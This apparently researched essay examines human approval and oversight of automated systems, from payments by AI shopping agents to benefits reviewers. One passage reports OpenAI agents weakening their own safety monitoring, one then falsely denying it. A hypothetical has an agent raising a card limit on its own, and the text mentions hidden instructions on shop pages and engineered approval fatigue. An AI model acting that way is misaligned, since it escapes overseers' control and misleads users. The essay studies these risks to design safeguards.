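Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code, so Marta has to approve the €95 payment if she still wants the shoes. She also has to approve the new payment if shop A has sold out and the agent tries to pay €80 to shop B. The bank's software rejects a changed payment, whereas nothing forced the benefits agency to send a recalculated order back to the clerk.

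The code from Marta's approval does not identify the goods, so it would still be valid if the agent bought the wrong size from shop A for €80. It also does not show that she read the screen before touching it. If she has given the agent the means to approve payments for her, she may see no screen at all. Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) treats valid authorisation as one of the key questions when a customer delegates to an agent, and notes that the EU has no special regime for such payments. The law firm expects disputes to depend on whether the customer authorised the particular payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it.

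A customer can also approve several payments together. In answer to a company's question, the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, said that the code for a batch must match the total amount and the specified payees. The company had pointed out that a batch may contain thousands of account numbers. A manager who approves a €2 million batch can check the total in a second but cannot realistically read every payee. Legally, this is one decision about thousands of payments. That is close to the batch signing that Cigna's doctors allegedly practised, although a payroll that somebody has already checked is much less worrying.

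### When the bank does not need to ask

The EU standards also contain exceptions, and some would let the agent's €95 payment go through without strong authentication. If Marta once added shop A to her bank's list of trusted payees, perhaps a year ago, the bank may skip strong authentication for payments of any amount to that shop. Banks may also skip it for many payments of up to €30, within limits on their number or total value, and for some larger payments that their software rates as low-risk.

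A payment made without authentication still requires consent. If Marta disputes the €95, the bank's record that someone used her card is not necessarily enough to prove she agreed. Her instructions to the agent matter a great deal here. If she said "anything under €100", she probably agreed, but if she said "the €80 pair", she has a good argument that she did not.

A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of the present law but has not yet passed. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position in October 2026. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament plans to vote on 14 December. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so payments that agents make next year will still fall under the current rules.

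The April compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would require the customer's bank to monitor every payment for fraud before executing it, and the recipient's bank to do the same before making the money available. If the customer's bank could not show that both checks took place, it would have to refund the payment unless the customer acted fraudulently. This burden of proof is unusually strong, but the bank could meet it by showing that software made the checks, without any human review.

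Agents may also make the monitoring harder. Under the text, banks may compare a payment with the customer's typical behaviour, such as their usual use of login details. An agent behaves differently from its owner, so a bank might mistake a legitimate agent's payment for fraud. If the bank adjusts its software to accept agents, it might miss a stolen login.

The new rules would protect customers less when someone tricks their AI agents. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) describes a new refund right for consumers whom a fraudster manipulates by impersonating their payment provider. That right would not apply when a fake shop hides instructions to an AI agent in its product page, because the shop is not impersonating the payment provider. The customer would have to argue instead that she never authorised the payment.

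### The American test

US law on debit payments starts from who made the transfer and with whose authority. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, the federal rule that implements it, a transfer is unauthorised if three conditions hold:

- someone other than the consumer initiated it
- that person had no actual authority to do so
- the consumer received no benefit

There is an exception if the consumer gave someone her card or login. Transfers by that person do not count as unauthorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary applies this even if that person exceeds the authority she gave. If Marta lived in Ohio and lent her brother her debit card to spend $80 at shop A, and he spent $95 at shop B, she would have to bear the loss or recover it from him.

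Regulation E was not written for AI agents, and a court could apply it to them in two ways. If the court treats the agent as Marta's tool, she initiated the transfer herself, so it is not unauthorised. If it treats the company that runs the agent as the initiator, the company is probably in the same position as the brother, because Marta gave it her login. Either way, she has a weaker claim against her bank than she would in Europe, where a code for €80 could not have authorised a payment of €95.

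The bank has the burden of proving that a transfer was authorised, but it can largely meet that burden by showing that the customer handed over her login. Her position might improve if the bank had issued the agent a separate credential limited to $80 at shop A, because the bank would then have failed to enforce its own limit. Credit cards have different rules, including a $50 cap on liability for unauthorised use, but a cardholder who let an agent use the card faces a similar dispute over the agent's authority.

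### Senator Warner's bill

Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill on consumer agents on 29 June 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* calls it the first draft federal law to deal with the power of such agents. The bill is largely a competition measure. Platforms with more than 50 million US customers would have to give users' agents access on the same terms as the users themselves, and the agents would owe duties to their users.

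The draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) covers agents that a user has "expressly authorized" to act in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". It does not require the user to approve individual purchases.

| Provision | What it does for a $95 purchase | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Express authorisation | The user has allowed the agent to shop on the platform | Standing authorisation |
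| Limited scope | The agent must stay within what the user allowed | Terms of the standing authorisation |
| Revocation | The user can prevent the next purchase | Power to stop |
| Real-time records | The user can find out about the purchase | Evidence for later review |
| Permission before delegating | The user decides whether another company's agent may take over | Prior decision on who acts, standing authorisation for what it buys |

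The draft's duty to get permission before delegating comes closest to requiring a human decision before an act. The permission must be "express, specific, and revocable", so a line in the terms of service that lets the agent use any partner should not be enough. But the draft refers to an "artificial intelligence system operated by another entity", so an agent could arguably pass the shopping to a second agent from the same company without asking.

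A user also cannot waive the agent's duties by clicking through a contract. The agent must not act in ways "inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user", which would help someone who asked for running shoes and received a monthly subscription to them. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a person who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The firm notes that the bill does not settle when an agent binds its user or who bears the loss if the agent exceeds its authority. A user whose registered agent breached its duties could therefore still owe the hotel for the room.

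Warner formally introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on 21 July. The bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, 2026) and has not become law.

### What a standing authorisation has to settle

A standing authorisation is easier to justify for shopping than for most of the decisions in earlier sections. Marta chooses to use the agent, and she bears most of the cost if it buys bad shoes. A benefits manager's general rule can suspend the wrong claimant's payments, and a drone that a commander sends out for two hours can hit the wrong person. In both cases, the mistake harms someone other than the person who gave the authorisation.

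Requiring approval for every purchase could weaken Marta's control. If she gets twenty requests a day for things like milk and printer paper, she will probably start approving them without reading, including a request to spend €900. It makes sense to let the agent place a €12 grocery order on its own, since that is hardly a material action, and to require her decision on a €12,000 transfer, which can be one.

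That only works if the authorisation has definite terms. Osborne Clarke recommends specifying the permitted merchants, amounts and categories, with limits on frequency and conditions under which the agent must go back to the customer. For Marta, this might mean:

- groceries from shops A and C only
- up to €100 an order and €300 a month
- no subscriptions and no changes to her accounts
- a new approval for any other shop
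- expiry on 31 March

Each term prevents something the others would allow. With a limit of €100 an order and no monthly limit, thirty orders could cost her €3,000 without breaking any rule. Without an expiry date, the agent might still be shopping for a household of four after two people have moved out. No list will anticipate everything, so the agent should ask by default in cases the list doesn't cover.

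Recent incidents at OpenAI suggest that telling an agent to do a task is a poor way to define what it may do. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that on 20 October 2026 the company described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

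Neither case involved a purchase, and two cases cannot show how often this happens, but a purchase could go wrong in the same way. For example, Marta might tell her agent to get the shoes by Friday, and the agent might raise the €50 limit on her card in her banking app because that is the quickest way to finish. She authorised the purchase but probably never thought about the limit. Warner's draft makes this more plausible because it lets users delegate "account settings" as well as purchases. The change would probably breach the agent's duty to respect her reasonable expectations, but that duty would help her only after the money had been spent.

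An approval should therefore state which steps an agent may take, as well as the result it should achieve. It should not allow the agent to change its limits, and the bank should enforce those limits where the agent cannot reach them. Records should also be kept where the agent cannot reach them. Under Warner's draft, the agent logs its own actions and need not produce entries that the user previously told it to delete. After the false denial at OpenAI, it would be unwise to rely on that log without the bank's or the shop's own record.

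### Checks that run faster than people

US securities regulation shows how this can work when nobody has time to approve anything. Trading software can send thousands of orders a second. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, known as the Market Access Rule, does not ask a person to review them. Instead, a broker that gives customers access to an exchange must have automated controls that run before each order reaches the market. The controls must be reasonably designed to block:

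- orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit
- orders whose price or size looks wrong
- apparent duplicates
- orders that break rules which traders must satisfy in advance

The broker must normally keep these controls under its own "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot raise the limit to let its software trade more. People set the thresholds, receive reports after trades and review the system regularly, and the broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. But a program accepts or rejects each order. This is a standing authorisation with a mandatory automated check, and calling it human approval before execution would be misleading.

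Knight Capital's losses in 2012 show why the limits have to be part of the software. On 1 August, a faulty update caused the firm's system to keep sending orders while it processed 212 small customer orders. According to the SEC's 2013 settlement order, the system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second, and Knight lost over $460 million. The firm had set a $2 million limit for the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not linked that account to automated controls on the firm's overall exposure. Before the market opened, its systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Human reviewers could not have approved 1,500 trades a second, but a working automated limit could have stopped the trading within moments.

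The rule mainly protects brokers, other traders and the market from orders that are too large, too many or obviously mispriced. It gives much less protection to a customer whose order is wrong but looks ordinary. Suppose an investor asks an agent to buy 500 shares in one company, and it buys 500 in another with a similar name. The order passes every check because the price is normal, the investor has the money and the order isn't a duplicate.

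## Evidence that a reviewer really decided

If a law requires a human decision, someone may later have to prove that a human made one. A broker can show what its automated limits did, because the program either blocked an order or let it through. A reviewer's judgment leaves only indirect evidence, most of which can exist even if the reviewer made no judgment. Uber told a Dutch court that teams of people had reviewed its drivers' cases, but did not convince the judges that the reviewers had contributed anything.

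| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Someone with the reviewer's pen or login approved the action | When this happened, and whether the reviewer read anything |
| Timestamp set by an independent system | The approval came before execution | Whether the reviewer gave it any thought |
| Log of what was on the screen | Which facts the reviewer could have seen | Whether the reviewer read them |
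| Written reasons | Someone connected the facts of this case to the result | Whether the reasons came from the reviewer, a template or a program |
| Time per case | A review was too short to be real | Whether a longer review was careful |
| Override rate | Reviewers can refuse, and sometimes do | Whether they refuse the right cases |
| Seeded error test | How many known errors the reviewers catch | Whether anyone judged a particular real case properly |

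The timestamp is the easiest of these to record and the hardest to dispute, provided that neither the reviewer nor the reviewer's manager can change it. Such a timestamp would have exposed the backdated approvals at the IRS.

A log of what the reviewer saw should store the screen's content, because a link to the file would show only its latest version. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a study of approval screens for AI agents, treats a screen without the action's details, the applicable policy or the agent's earlier steps as "conventional". Nobody could make an informed decision from such a screen, so a log that shows one will count against the agency.

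Written reasons are the best evidence that a reviewer really decided a particular case if they mention something that the software's output did not contain. A reason such as "Payslip from a Belfast employer dated 28 July, so the claimant still works in the UK" is specific to one file, unlike "No evidence of entitlement", which would fit thousands.

The override rate and the seeded error test measure the reviewers' work as a whole, so they cannot show whether anyone read a particular claimant's file. A court is also unlikely to find enough evidence in her file alone. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias, because establishing a psychological bias usually takes many data points. They expect proof to come mainly from experts who examine the working conditions, the instructions and the timestamps.

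It is also easier to tell whether a reviewer really decided when the right answer is known, which is not always possible. In an example Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, a developer promises that its hiring software will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The software then selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the rate for women is 75% of the rate for men, and the human overseer accepts the result. The overseer may have trusted the software too much, or may have reasonably concluded that the selection was fair. A seeded error test avoids this difficulty because the correct answers are known, but it therefore provides little evidence about cases that depend on judgment.

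### Tying an approval to one action

A perfect record of an approval is useless if the system then does something else. One way to link them is this:

1. The software writes out the complete action, such as "suspend payments for one child from Friday", together with the evidence in the file.
2. It computes a hash of that text, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character.
3. The reviewer sees that version and approves it. A separate server records the hash, the reviewer's identity and the time.
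4. Just before execution, the payment system computes the hash again from the order it is about to carry out and the current file. If the codes differ, it refuses and sends the case back.

If the order now covers two children, the codes differ and the old approval is void. European payment law already requires something similar for the amount and the payee. Hashing the evidence as well goes further than that law. If the claimant sends in a payslip on Wednesday, the approval no longer counts even though the order is the same, because the reviewer never saw the payslip. Even a change-of-address letter would send the case back. An agency that finds this too strict could hash only the documents that bear on the decision and let each approval expire after two days.

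The hash has to cover everything that determines the action's effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent asking permission to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. If the hash covers only the command, someone could change the script without voiding the approval. The paper found that prompts showing a command instead of its effect contributed to 31 of 290 reports about agents and users' files.

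*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some tools let the reviewer edit an action before approving it, in which case the hash must be computed from the edited version. The system also must not treat silence as approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says an agent should pause before a consequential action and resume only on "an explicit, recorded decision".

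### Ten thousand cases and five reviewers

Suppose an agency's software proposes 10,000 actions a week, and five reviewers work 40 hours each. Their 200 hours allow an average of at most 72 seconds per case. If 300 hard cases take ten minutes each, the other 9,700 get about 56 seconds each, assuming nobody takes a break.

Whether 72 seconds is enough depends on what the reviewer has to check. A reviewer can check a date of birth in that time but not read six months of payslips. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimate that court attorneys in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each debt case that the defendant has not answered. At that pace, the agency's reviewers would finish 3,000 cases a week.

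The reviewers override 1% of the proposals, or 100 a week. Each of these situations would produce that figure:

| | Wrong proposals | Wrong ones refused | Right ones refused | Wrong actions that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful reviewers | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, hurried reviewers | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Poor system, reviewers who refuse 1% at random | 1,000 | 10 | 90 | 990 |

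In the last row, reviewers rubber-stamp the system's output and refuse a few cases for show. An agency may get this result if it tells its staff that a refusal rate of zero would look bad. Real figures are just as ambiguous. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a trial in which judges followed the recommendations of a tool for pretrial decisions 70% of the time. Neither figure shows whether the officers or the judges disagreed in the right cases.

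The agency then plants 20 wrong proposals among the real ones, and the reviewers catch 12, or 60%. With only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is wide, from about 39% to 78%. It still rules out both the careful reviewers in the table, who would have caught all 20, and the hurried ones, who catch one error in ten and would have caught about two.

The agency can now estimate how many real errors take effect. If all 100 real overrides were correct and reviewers catch 60% of errors, the system made about 167 errors that week and 67 of them took effect. Across the interval for the catch rate, the number that took effect would range from about 28 to 158. The agency could narrow that range by repeating the test. If the reviewers caught 120 of 200 over ten weeks, the interval for the catch rate would be about 53% to 67%.

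The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) planted several kinds of error in figures that people had to check. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that they had to understand the rules of the task to recognise. An agency could therefore inflate its result by planting simple errors such as swapped digits. A fair test would copy mistakes that earlier appeals or audits have found.

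A reviewer could also catch all 20 planted cases by refusing everything, so the agency has to measure how many correct proposals the reviewers refuse. The planted cases must never take effect, so the agency has to use invented claimants or block the orders after approval. Airports already test screeners with planted cases. According to the EDPS, Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images of luggage and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them.

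Thoroughly reviewing a random sample of approved cases would measure the error rate directly. The EDPS warns that such sampling usually happens after the decisions have taken effect, but an agency could sample approved cases before execution.

### Experiments on people who check machines

Beck and colleagues randomly assigned 2,784 people to versions of a dull but realistic task of reading greenhouse gas emissions from tables in company reports. Each table came with a figure supposedly supplied by AI, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

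Half the participants had to type the correct number whenever they rejected a figure. This extra work made them reject fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so they let more errors through but their overall accuracy did not fall. Many agencies create the same imbalance when they require written reasons only for refusals. Requiring the same amount of writing for either decision would be better.

A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Time per case was a poor guide to quality, since people spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they got it right or wrong. Those who took longer over the whole task did somewhat better after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but the raw correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. Four seconds was good evidence against the lawyer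 in *Bock*, but these results give no reason to think that a 70-second review is better than a 50-second one.

Training may help reviewers reject wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US military academy to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seconds, then showed them advice and let them change their answers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public. The cadets had received military and AI training, but the study cannot show that this caused the difference, and the public had taken the test three years earlier.

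The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably misleading, because it appears to count everyone who did not change their answer, including people who were right from the start.

People who supervise AI agents do worse than the cadets. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved an agent's actions one by one let through 96 of the 238 actions that overstepped its task, or 40%. Among the first 94 people in the study, rules that participants had written in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than individual approval did, though the group that wrote rules had only 16 people. This is modest evidence that a bad review can still be better than a standing authorisation.

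According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Anthropic and Perplexity both identify a core vulnerability called approval fatigue, in which users get used to an agent's prompts and stop reading them. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause this fatigue deliberately.

The strongest recent evidence that review can work comes from Worledge and colleagues. They first audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment, a ruling against someone who did not respond to the lawsuit. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in a random sample, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment.

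They then gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per case. Half also had an AI assistant that judged each legal requirement and highlighted the passages it relied on. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about 26% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right.

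The assistant probably helped because the answers were in the documents and the highlighted passages made them quick to verify. It helped less with questions that needed more reasoning. Both groups caught only half of the six cases with faulty proof of who owned the debt, the kind of question nobody at the law firm in *Bock* had checked. Explanations that are easy to read but hard to verify can do harm. In a 2021 experiment cited by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

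These results are consistent with what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes, that automation bias appears to vary by task, interface and accountability. An agency therefore cannot assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of errors as reviewers in another study, and has to test them on its own cases.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green argues that these rules can do more harm than having no formal safeguard, because people usually cannot correct an algorithm reliably, but a law that requires them to do so makes the algorithm look safe. An agency can then adopt a system it could not otherwise defend. If policymakers trust a system so little that they want staff to override it often, Green thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

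Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court doubted the program's accuracy and fairness but allowed judges to consult it in sentencing if they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and when the score does change one, the judge's discretion has not removed the doubts about its accuracy.

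Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce experimental evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm. The agency would then need approval from the public or an elected body.

One reply to Green is that it is better to ask under what conditions oversight works than whether it works. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four conditions: a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the ability to act on one's own judgment, and intentions that fit the role. Green partly accepts this, saying that how far better design can help is an open empirical question, and mentions promising results from asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's output.

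There is also evidence that some reviewers improve decisions. *Man and machine* cites a study in which a subset of judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. The payroll check in HMRC's pilot worked because staff had information that the travel data lacked, and removing the staff check would have made the errors worse. Green does not want to remove reviewers.

These replies weaken Green's claim that oversight rarely works, but they do not answer the point about legitimacy. A law that accepts the mere presence of a reviewer still lends legitimacy to a bad system. If the agency must prove how often its reviewers catch errors before it may use the system, the law lends much less legitimacy and comes close to what Green proposes. That requirement would not help with a system that is unjust even when it works perfectly. Green puts police face recognition in this category, and no override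 rate could settle whether it belongs there.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS reaches similar conclusions by listing assumptions about oversight that it considers mistaken.

- On the technology, people assume that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand unusual cases to a human.
- On how humans and technology interact, they assume that automation does not influence human judgment, that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it, and that the human has authority to decide. They also assume that humans and machines work better together, that reviewers have a workable way to override the system, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings.
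- On the reviewers themselves, they assume that these people know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions.

"Mistaken" here means unsafe to take for granted. The EDPS itself recommends explanations, for instance, while warning that they can increase misplaced trust.

Its examples show why a record of the software is not enough to show that a reviewer really decided. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups. Advisers could override it, but they were overworked, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An inspector who examined only the software would have found a working override. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for reviewing automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but performance targets rewarded them for issuing more notices.

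The assumption about intentions is the hardest to test. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. Such a reviewer might catch every planted typing error and still approve discriminatory refusals because the system's bias suits the employer.

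### What proof costs

Most of this evidence is also surveillance of employees. A log of every screen a reviewer opens, and for how long, can protect a claimant, but a manager can also use it to push reviewers to work faster. The measurements also become less useful as evidence when they turn into targets. If the agency requires at least 30 seconds per case, a reviewer can meet the requirement by opening the file and waiting before clicking, without considering the case.

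Seeded error tests are also a poor way to judge individual reviewers. With 20 planted cases and five reviewers, each reviewer gets four. A reviewer who catches two of the four could have a true catch rate from about 15% to 85%. The agency should use weekly results to judge the process, and give individual reviewers feedback without punishing them for a single test.

Writing reasons takes time from the review. At 40 words a minute, a reviewer needs 45 seconds to type 30 words, which leaves 27 of the 72 seconds for reading the file. Most reviewers would paste a standard sentence. An AI model could write a different, plausible reason for each file, which would make written reasons even weaker evidence that a person had thought about the case.

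One answer is to ask the reviewer for reasons in a random one in 50 cases, immediately after the decision, whether it was yes or no. Each week, this would produce 200 explanations and take about two and a half hours of typing. The other claimants would get no individual reasons, so this works only where the law does not entitle them to any.

Good records also make it easier to blame the reviewer. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false face recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. According to Green, the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The scholar Madeleine Elish, cited by the EDPS, calls people in the detective's position "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for a system's failure as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash.

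The approval bears the reviewer's name, but nothing in the record identifies the person who decided how many reviewers to hire. The review record should therefore also show the workload, the system's known error rate and who approved both. The agency would need 17 reviewers to give each case the four minutes that the Los Angeles court attorneys have. It has only five, and they did not choose the staffing level under which they missed eight planted errors.
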